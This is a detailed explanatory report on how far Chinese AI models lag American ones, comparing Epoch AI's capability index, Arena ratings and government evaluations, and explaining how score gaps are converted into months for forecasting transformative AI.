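# How far China trails the United States in AI, and whether a one-year lag changes forecasts of transformative AI

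## What it means to say that China is behind in AI

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and the American ones have led since 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in data to December 2025 that every model at the top of its capability index was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) collects other estimates, which vary widely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that a Chinese company matches each new best American model after roughly six to 18 months.

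The gap matters to forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They usually extend trends in the best existing models, which in practice are American. A careful forecaster gives a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date, rather than a single date. In a hypothetical example, the probability of arrival is 10 per cent by the end of 2028, 50 per cent by the end of 2034 and 85 per cent by the end of 2060, with the remaining 15 per cent on later or never. The date at 50 per cent is the median, which is often the only figure people quote.

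The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given date, either in the world or in one country, so China has a frontier of its own. A model consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the system produces useful output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers and sells access. An open-weight model's weights are posted publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Its training data and history can still be secret, so open-weight does not mean open-source, as the computer scientist James Landay points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

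Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed, so a comparison of open with closed models often serves as a comparison of China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results, but they would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most claims about who is ahead start from benchmark scores, but a model can do very well on one benchmark and badly on another.

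### Three forecasts that a lag could change

The lag, or the leader's lead, is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. It could affect forecasts of first arrival (the date on which any country first has transformative AI), of when China will have it, or of which country will have it first.

A one-year lag has very different effects on forecasts of when transformative AI will first arrive, when China will have it, and which country will have it first. A first-arrival forecast that extends American trends already reflects the leader's pace, so China's lag barely changes it, and adding a year would be a mistake. China's date falls later than the American one by the lag at the time transformative AI arrives, which may differ from today's. Adding a year to the American date to get China's is therefore roughly right if the lag holds. A year's lead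 makes the United States more likely than China to be first, but a forecast that spreads over many years leaves time for the order to change.

### Months behind and points behind

News reports tend to confuse the lag with the score gap, which is the difference between two models' test scores on the same date. Either can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a leading country's best score on some test rises by 2 points a month until month 6 and by 1 point a month after that, and a following country reaches each of the leader's scores exactly six months later. The score gap shrinks from 12 points at month 6 to 6 points at month 12, while the lag stays at six months.

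| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 118 | 112 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 124 | 118 | 6 points | 6 months |

Between months 6 and 12 the score gap halves, but the follower is still as many months behind as before. The gap shrinks because the leader's progress has slowed and the follower's has not slowed yet. A test with a maximum score can also make the follower seem to be catching up when its lag in months hasn't changed, because the leader runs out of points to gain while the follower's score is still rising.

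In 2026, Chinese models may have drawn closer to closed models in time while staying about as far behind in capability. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, reads the two ranges as roughly the same amount of progress because the whole field had sped up, so there are fewer months in the gap, "but the months are denser now".

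Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or by 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Forecasters need the gap in months because they are predicting dates, while the gap in points is the one to use for comparing how Chinese and American models perform today.

### Four things that can be behind

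Most published estimates concern released models, because outsiders can test them. But a release date depends partly on business decisions and partly on how long a company spends on safety checks. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) guesses in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that more thorough testing by American companies could hide another month of their lead.

AI companies can use their models internally before releasing them. The American company Anthropic launched a model called Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes from the company's documentation that employees had access to a version from 24 February. Public announcements would therefore have dated the American frontier about six weeks late. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so the lag between laboratories could be longer or shorter than the one the public sees.

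"Behind" can also refer to inputs such as chips, electricity, researchers and data, and neither country leads on all of them. The experts Tuquero interviewed said the United States had a commanding lead in the quality and quantity of AI chips, while China had the advantage in generating electricity. In 2022, 57 per cent of the most elite researchers worked in the United States, but more of the top-tier researchers there came from China than from any other country. These differences can't be converted directly into a lag in months. A company can be short of chips and still produce a strong model, as Moonshot AI of Beijing showed in July 2026. Within days of launching its new model, it had to stop taking subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

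China could also be behind in using AI, in the economy or by the military. A country with the second-best models could still get more out of them than its rival does. Evidence on this is thin, and Tuquero's experts considered the available figures on which models companies prefer generally unreliable. The newsletter Interconnects observes that AI adoption began later in China, which leaves Chinese laboratories free to spend more of their scarce chips on training. This may have helped them narrow the gap in models.

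In this report, "behind" refers to AI models, both released and unreleased. Chips and other inputs are discussed as an explanation for that lag. Assessing whether China is behind in economic or military use of AI would require different evidence.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the model that overwhelmed its servers, on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On Arena, which ranks models by people's blind preferences between their outputs, K3 immediately became the first Chinese model to lead in front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that visitors see. According to The Decoder, it scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

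Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring that America's commanding lead was gone, but said further down that newer American systems could restore some of it. Axios' coverage also varied between articles. A first-day report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), had warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 does real work, and *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026), from 18 July, described the lead as only "all but erased".

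Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China's lag as shrinking very quickly, from as much as five years to a few months. The five-year figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's measurements, in which the widest gap since 2023 was 14 months.

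Moonshot itself claimed less. Its announcement conceded that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. And most people who tried to put a number on the distance came out with months:

- On 15 July, the day before the launch, Anthropic's head of national-security policy had put the American lead at "roughly six to nine months", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Model to Challenge Top U.S. Systems*. He had an obvious interest in the subject, since his company accuses Moonshot of training on its models' outputs.
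- Interconnects, which is much more impressed by K3, thought that a debated six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.
- Thezvi's answer was at least four months, with six as his median guess. Part of his reasoning needs no index at all: K3 still seemed solidly behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the gap had to be more than three months.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had earlier estimated that a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. CAISI and the British institute evaluated K3 together, and on 23 July UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models in preliminary tests of hacking ability. The report did not estimate the lag in months, and the tests covered only that field.

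The headline and the estimates disagree largely because they rest on different tests. In front-end coding, K3 had no lag. On a broad index of mostly practical tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ranked it third in the world and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 49 days earlier. K3 did worse in hard mathematics. It solved about 39 per cent of the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, where some American models came close to 90 per cent. According to scaling01, it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. Someone could therefore use K3 to report in the same week that China was level, seven weeks behind or more than seven months behind, depending on the test. Axios relied mainly on Arena's ranking, and one favourable ranking is not enough to show that the lead has gone.

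The choice of number mattered politically. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took K3 as evidence that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. Thezvi complained that much of Washington had already concluded several times, from one impressive benchmark, that the American lead was over. The debate continued in mid-September, when the Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

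Combining many tests into one index avoids relying on a single favourable ranking, but different indexes still give different lags. Scaling01 calculated K3's lag as about one and a half months on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months on Epoch AI's, though the Epoch AI score was preliminary and unofficial.

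## How a difference in test scores becomes a number of months

Scaling01's two figures for Kimi K3's lag are derived from test scores. To convert scores into months, an analyst has to put models from different years on one scale and then find the date when the leading country reached the follower's current level. Both steps involve choices, some of which change the result by several months.

### One scale for models that took different tests

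A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to measure a lag. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, the best score rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within a year, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A test can't rank the best models once they have almost mastered it, and most models from 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to rank today's best.

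Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that combines results from many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. As scaling01 explains, Epoch applies the method to whole benchmarks and estimates two numbers for each. The difficulty is the ability a model needs in order to score 50 per cent. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as ability increases. In the standard version of the theory, the formula is:

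predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the models' actual scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as it shares some benchmarks with other models.

An invented example shows why this is better than averaging raw scores. Two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, but the hard one has a difficulty of 155 and the easy one has a difficulty of 130. Two models have abilities of 150 and 158.

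| Benchmark | Model at 150 | Model at 158 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 155 | 27% | 65% | 38 points |
| Difficulty 130 | 98.2% | 99.6% | 1.4 points |

The distance between the models is the same in both rows. They would look equal on the easy benchmark alone, but the ECI formula accounts for the benchmark's difficulty. Scaling01 gives a real example from Anthropic's internal version of the index. On that scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of slightly below 130. The formula predicts that Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would get slightly less than half of the questions right, and it got 50.4 per cent.

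The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The American frontier rose from 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to the scores Epoch used in a September 2026 trend analysis. Because a score of zero has no meaning, the gap between two models can be measured in points but not as a percentage.

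The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. K3 is strong in front-end coding and weak in hard mathematics, and its ECI falls somewhere between the two.

### Counting back to an equal American model

To compare the two countries, Epoch AI lists the models that set a national record on the ECI when they came out. For each day, it takes China's best score so far and finds the last time America's best was the same or lower, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The time since then is that day's lag. Over all the days up to December 2025, the lag ranges from four to 14 months and averages seven, which is the figure in Epoch's headline. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

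DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. The first American models with higher scores were OpenAI's o4-mini, at 144.9, and o3, at 146.8. Both were released on 16 April 2025, 229 days (about 7.5 months) earlier.

The count could also start from the last American record that V3.2 had matched, the 144.0 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored. That model came out on 25 March, which makes the lag 8.2 months. The choice hardly matters here because Google and OpenAI released their models three weeks apart.

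The choice of which American model to compare against matters a great deal for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scored 139.3. That was 130 days after OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.4, and 34 days after o1, which scored 142.3. R1 was therefore about four months behind if matched to o1-mini, or about one month behind if matched to o1. Its score is almost exactly halfway between the two, so if American progress had been smooth, a fair estimate of the lag would be about 2.7 months.

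Epoch's description of its rule fits either count, since o1-mini was still the leading American model on the day before o1 came out. But if R1 had counted as 34 days behind, the minimum for the whole period could not have been four months. Epoch evidently counts from the release of the last American model that China has matched, which gives the longer lag. Even this count doesn't reproduce Epoch's range exactly, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 91 days, which should have made the minimum three months. The ends of the range are best taken as approximate.

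The lag also depends on the date it is measured. China's best score stays the same until a new Chinese model beats it, so the lag grows by one day each day and then drops. The table applies both ways of counting to Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Date | China's best model | Time since the last American record it had matched | Time since the first American record more than a point above it |
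|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months (o1-mini) | 1.1 months (o1) |
| 15 July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 7.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.1 months (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 6.8 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.9 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

K3's release immediately cut the estimated lag by more than two and a half months, but the lag had grown back by more than half that amount by 1 September because no Chinese model had beaten K3. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release will nearly always be among the lowest of the year, and much of the commentary on K3 dates from the week it came out.

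A trend line smooths out these jumps. Epoch's fitted line for the American frontier reached K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February 2026, 5.1 months before K3 came out. Scaling01 also fitted a line to the Chinese records and found a gap of 6.1 months between the two lines. That method treats part of K3's jump as luck. Scaling01 still prefers it, but concedes that it could underrate K3 if the model marks a real change of pace.

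Epoch's published average stops at the end of 2025. The latest comparison of an American and a Chinese model attributed to Epoch is second-hand, from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November 2026. The article puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 came out first, so the figure can't be the time between their releases. It is presumably a score gap converted into months. At the recent American pace of 14 ECI points a year, that gap would be seven or eight points.

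The article doesn't give the scores, but the figure is plausible because it matches the last row of the table and is close to other estimates. CAISI judged Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2 of June 2026, about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress used the ECI to estimate a gap of about 6.5 months, though this too is second-hand. Nobody has measured a nine-month gap like the one in the Tom's Hardware headline, which is a projection of what may happen if American restrictions have a real effect.

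All these figures measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the American frontier was where China's is now. Scaling01 separates this from the forward-looking lag, which is the time China will need to reach today's American level. The difference can be large. K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure when it came out, but scaling01's trend lines put China at the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Using the trends of Moonshot or Z.ai alone shortens the forward-looking lag to just under nine months.

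Forecasting when China will match a US capability requires the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure until China has matched it. The backward count is a good substitute only if both countries keep advancing at the same speed.

### How far statistical error moves the answer

Epoch estimates the uncertainty of its scores by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the index. It does this hundreds of times, and the spread of a model's scores shows how much its ECI depends on which results happened to be available.

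The interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2. Those 6.2 points equal about five months of American progress at 14 or 15 points a year. If its true score were at the bottom of the interval, V3.2 would have been behind o1, from December 2024, and its lag, counted from the first American record to beat it, would have been 11.5 months. At the top, it would have matched o3, and the lag would have been 5.7 months. The best estimate is 7.5 months. The range from 5.7 to 11.5 months somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a mistake about a benchmark's difficulty tends to shift American and Chinese scores together.

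Epoch's scores for existing models also change as it adds results. By September 2026, V3.2's score had risen to 146.5 and its interval had shrunk to about three points, while o3 stood at 147.1. Epoch had written that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, but under its own one-point rule V3.2 now matched it. The lag on the day V3.2 came out is then counted from the next American record, o3-pro of June 2025, so the revised scores alone shorten it from 7.5 months to 5.7.

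Scaling01 first converted K3's score on Artificial Analysis's index into an ECI of 158.3, then calculated 155.5 from early benchmark results. The two estimates are more than two months of progress apart. Epoch's September table gives K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Both this score and Scaling01's second estimate put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the error in that estimate did not change the number of months.

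The biggest discrepancy is in Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. The gap averaged 8 points from 1 January to 28 May 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months at 14 points a year, or more than six at 15, but Epoch reports a lag of only four months.

Most of the difference comes from a generous rule for what counts as catching up. In each bootstrap round, Epoch compares the best open model with each earlier record-holder, and it counts the open model as having possibly caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of rounds. An open model that is probably worse can therefore pass, and it passes more easily when its score is less certain. Scores in this data were quite uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, had an ECI of 151.6 and an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch notes that the lag would rise from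 four months to six if the open model had to have the higher best estimate.

The four-month figure is a cautious measure, the age of the newest closed model that the data can't show to be better than the open one. Six months is closer to what most readers will take "months behind" to mean. Epoch adds that even its own figure may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

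Epoch's two averages, seven months for China up to 2025 and four months for open models in 2026, cover different groups of models and use different rules for a tie, so they don't show that the lag has nearly halved. Epoch's earlier figure for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, which suggests that the lag between open and closed models grew slightly in 2026.

Converting points into months also requires a rate of progress, and that rate has changed. According to Epoch's September analysis, models that reason step by step before answering have raised the frontier by 14 points a year since they appeared in September 2024. Models without this ability had raised it by 6 points a year. Another analysis by Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90 per cent, starting in April 2024. A gap of 8 points equals about seven months at 14 points a year and 16 months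 at 6 points a year.

This makes long-run comparisons in months misleading. China's longest lag, the 14 months it took to match GPT-4, came when the best American score was barely rising. When DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024 with a score of 125.5, the best American model scored 127.3, less than 2 points higher. When K3 came out, it scored 5 points below Claude Fable 5, the best American model. China's lag had become much shorter in months even though the gap in scores had grown.

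### Why other rankings show near parity

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, said in April that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. It based this on a gap of 2.7 per cent in the ratings that Arena derives from blind votes. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

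The percentage is the difference of 39 points divided by the lower rating, and it has no useful meaning. Arena ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players counts. The model with a lead of d points should win this share of votes:

share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the American model leads by 39 points, voters prefer it about 56 per cent of the time. That is a real but modest preference, since two equal models would get 50 per cent each. The 56 per cent is a better measure of the lead than the percentage difference between the ratings, which depends on an arbitrary starting point. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing a single prediction, but the difference would fall from 2.7 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

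The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The first figure is a ratio of ratings and the second is a difference in test marks, so comparing them can't show how far the gap has shrunk. The 2.7 per cent also can't be converted directly into months. To measure the lag in months, one would have to find out when an American model first reached a rating of 1,464.

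Votes also reflect some kinds of ability only weakly. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters choose between them by taste. A model that can solve much harder problems gains votes only when people pose such problems and can recognise the better answer. In February 2025, R1 came within 0.4 per cent of the best American model on Arena, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Heffernan gives the difference as five rating points, which means voters were split almost evenly. On the ECI, R1 was 3 points behind o1 at the time.

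Another parity claim came in October 2026 from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that he put the top Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. He compared scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4. LiveBench scores, unlike Arena ratings, have a meaningful zero, but the percentage gap still depends on whether one counts marks earned or marks lost. DeepSeek's model earned 3 per cent fewer marks than Anthropic's and lost 14 per cent more.

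Such small differences are usually explained by saturation, where the top models score so close to the maximum that they have little room to improve. Saturation has made the gap appear closed when it wasn't. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the gap first seemed to close in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. V3 even scored higher than GPT-4o on the ECI. But GPT-4o was no longer the leading model, because OpenAI had released o1 nine days before V3, and o1 scored more than 9 points higher on the ECI. Reasoning models led people to switch to harder benchmarks, where the gap was visible again.

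Saturation is a less convincing explanation for the LiveBench result. A score of 83 leaves room for improvement, and with the slope of the invented benchmarks above, the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 would amount to less than one ECI point. Saturation could still play some part if many of the remaining questions are nearly impossible, because then the practical maximum is well below 100. But it seems more likely that DeepSeek's model is about as good as the American ones at the kind of question on LiveBench. Lea's figure, however, rests on only one benchmark and one Chinese model. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift.

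The choice of benchmarks can change which model looks better, even when there are dozens. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 concerned vision or agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. The list included no test of long documents and no serious test of mathematics, where K3 is weak.

Companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese laboratories have unusually strong reasons to do so, because a high rank on a public index affects their share price and helps them raise money. It also describes subtle tuning as standard practice at many companies, which buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. Since the ECI relies largely on public benchmarks, tuning by Chinese companies would make its lag estimates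 too short as well.

### A three-point gap that became 18

Near parity on Artificial Analysis's index can disappear quickly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August 2026 GLM-5.3 had 60 and Claude Opus 5 had 63. GPT-5.6 Sol was only one point ahead of GLM-5.3. In late November the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

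China's best score fell by 13 points in about three months, although Chinese companies had released newer models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, as Tom's Hardware points out, so the score could fall without any model getting worse. The Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The American companies had also released much better models. Without scores for the same models under both methods, we can't tell how much of the gap's growth from 3 points to 18 came from the new tests and how much from the new models, so it doesn't show that China's lag grew sixfold.

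The August gap also depends on how the index weights its tests. Scaling01 calculates that agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the index when K3 came out, and Chinese models do best in these fields. The weights are a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis wants to measure economically useful work, and an index built for that purpose will give a different lag from one that includes research mathematics.

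### The case for taking parity seriously

The parity results still have some value, and some of the objections apply to the ECI too. It reduces everything to a single measure of ability, and its scores change when Epoch adds data. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, Arena has no upper limit on its ratings and takes its questions from users, so a company can't simply train its model on a fixed list of answers. If voters choose the Chinese model 44 per cent of the time, the lag is too small to matter for much of what they do with AI.

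The tests on which Chinese models do well are also arguably the relevant ones. Transformative AI by definition changes the economy, so a forecaster has reason to care more about useful work than about problems that only a few hundred mathematicians can solve. Scaling01 rejects the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of general ability but accepts that its rankings correlate well with users' experience. GLM-5.2 was close to the leading American models on several agentic benchmarks and beat some of them. It came second to Fable 5 in Arena's votes on web development.

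However, the parity results have been poor predictions. If the two countries had been level each time a ranking showed it, Chinese models should have set a world record on the ECI about as often as American ones, but none did in Epoch's data from 2023 to September 2026. DeepSeek drew level with GPT-4o just after OpenAI had moved on to o1. After R1's near tie on Arena in early 2025, OpenAI released o3 in April, and Chinese models took most of the year to match it. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, while people kept describing China as catching up or about to win.

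The exception that should most worry a forecaster is KernelBench, where K3 matched Fable 5. KernelBench tests whether a model can write the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need these programs to try out new designs quickly, so a model that writes them well can speed up AI development. One benchmark is weak evidence, but a country could be six months behind on the ECI and have no lag in a skill that helps it build the next model.

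## What American and British government tests found

Most of the tests behind the ECI are public, so a company can prepare its models for them. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests of Chinese models, partly with held-out benchmarks, which developers can't train on because the questions aren't public. Their 2026 estimates of China's lag range from four months to about eight, depending on the model and the subject.

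### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI (2026) set out its method in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in late April 2026. Like the ECI, the method uses item response theory, but it works with single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

probability = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

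σ stands for the function written out on the right. Unlike Epoch's formula, CAISI's has no slope parameter, so it treats every task as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, nine of which appear in the published results for V4 Pro. The tasks fall into five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain has equal weight, split evenly among its benchmarks.

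The published scores are spaced like Arena's ratings, so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If one model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. On a harder task, where the weaker model has a 10 per cent chance, the stronger one has a 53 per cent chance.

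### DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind

CAISI published its results for V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
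| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| All | Overall points | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

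V4 Pro's overall score is 460 points below that of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the true factor is probably between 11 and 18. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times V4 Pro's.

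This is hard to see from the percentages. On PortBench, for instance, scores of 78 and 44 per cent correspond to odds that differ by a factor of only 4.5. The formula applies to individual tasks, but a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose that both models always solve a third of the tasks on some test, both always fail another third, and V4 Pro has an even chance at each of the rest. V4 Pro would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 only about 64 per cent, even though GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of solving each task in the last group.

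CAISI got its eight months by comparing when models of similar ability were released, not by dividing 460 points by a rate of progress. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. It also drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line was ahead by about the same interval.

If GPT-5 is at about 800 points, American progress has also been uneven. American models gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then 261 points in only two or three months from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. At the slower pace, a country starting from V4 Pro would need almost 14 months to reach GPT-5.5, so the forward-looking lag could be much longer than eight months.

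### Close in mathematics, far behind elsewhere

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems. These results are a poor measure of how far V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5, because every model in the table scored at least 90 per cent in mathematics. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on each of three other tests: ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles; PortBench, which involves rewriting command-line programs in another programming language; and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security exercises.

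One explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on familiar public tests. V4 Pro was only five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 16 behind on PortBench, which is private. However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini has almost exactly the same profile, with 73 per cent on the public software test and 41 on the private one. PortBench may simply be a harder test, which would also widen the gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond isn't private at all, and V4 Pro did badly on it too. (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the exercises.)

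The eight-month estimate depends heavily on these three tests. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in late 2025, it also published scores for GPT-5. Four of the benchmarks also appear in the V4 Pro evaluation, and V4 Pro scores 3 to 11 points higher than GPT-5 on each. Changes in CAISI's set-up may explain some of the difference, especially on SWE-Bench Verified, where it is largest. But if V4 Pro only equals GPT-5 overall, it must have scored lower than GPT-5 on tests the two evaluations don't share, presumably the hard ones.

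Equal weighting of the domains makes those tests count for more. Leaving aside older benchmarks in the fit, ARC-AGI-2 has a fifth of the total weight because it is the only test of abstract reasoning, while each mathematics test has a fifteenth. ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond together have half. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points in a plain average of the nine percentages and by 20 points in an average by domain. CAISI's weighting is defensible, since three school mathematics contests measure much the same thing and most models have nearly mastered them. A forecaster who cares about long, practical tasks should probably prefer it, but another reasonable weighting would have produced a lag of less than eight months.

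### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek also conceded in its technical paper that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", a line Chris McGuire quotes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). According to McGuire, DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were all about half a year old. He and his colleague Jessica Brandt both put the American lead at about seven months.

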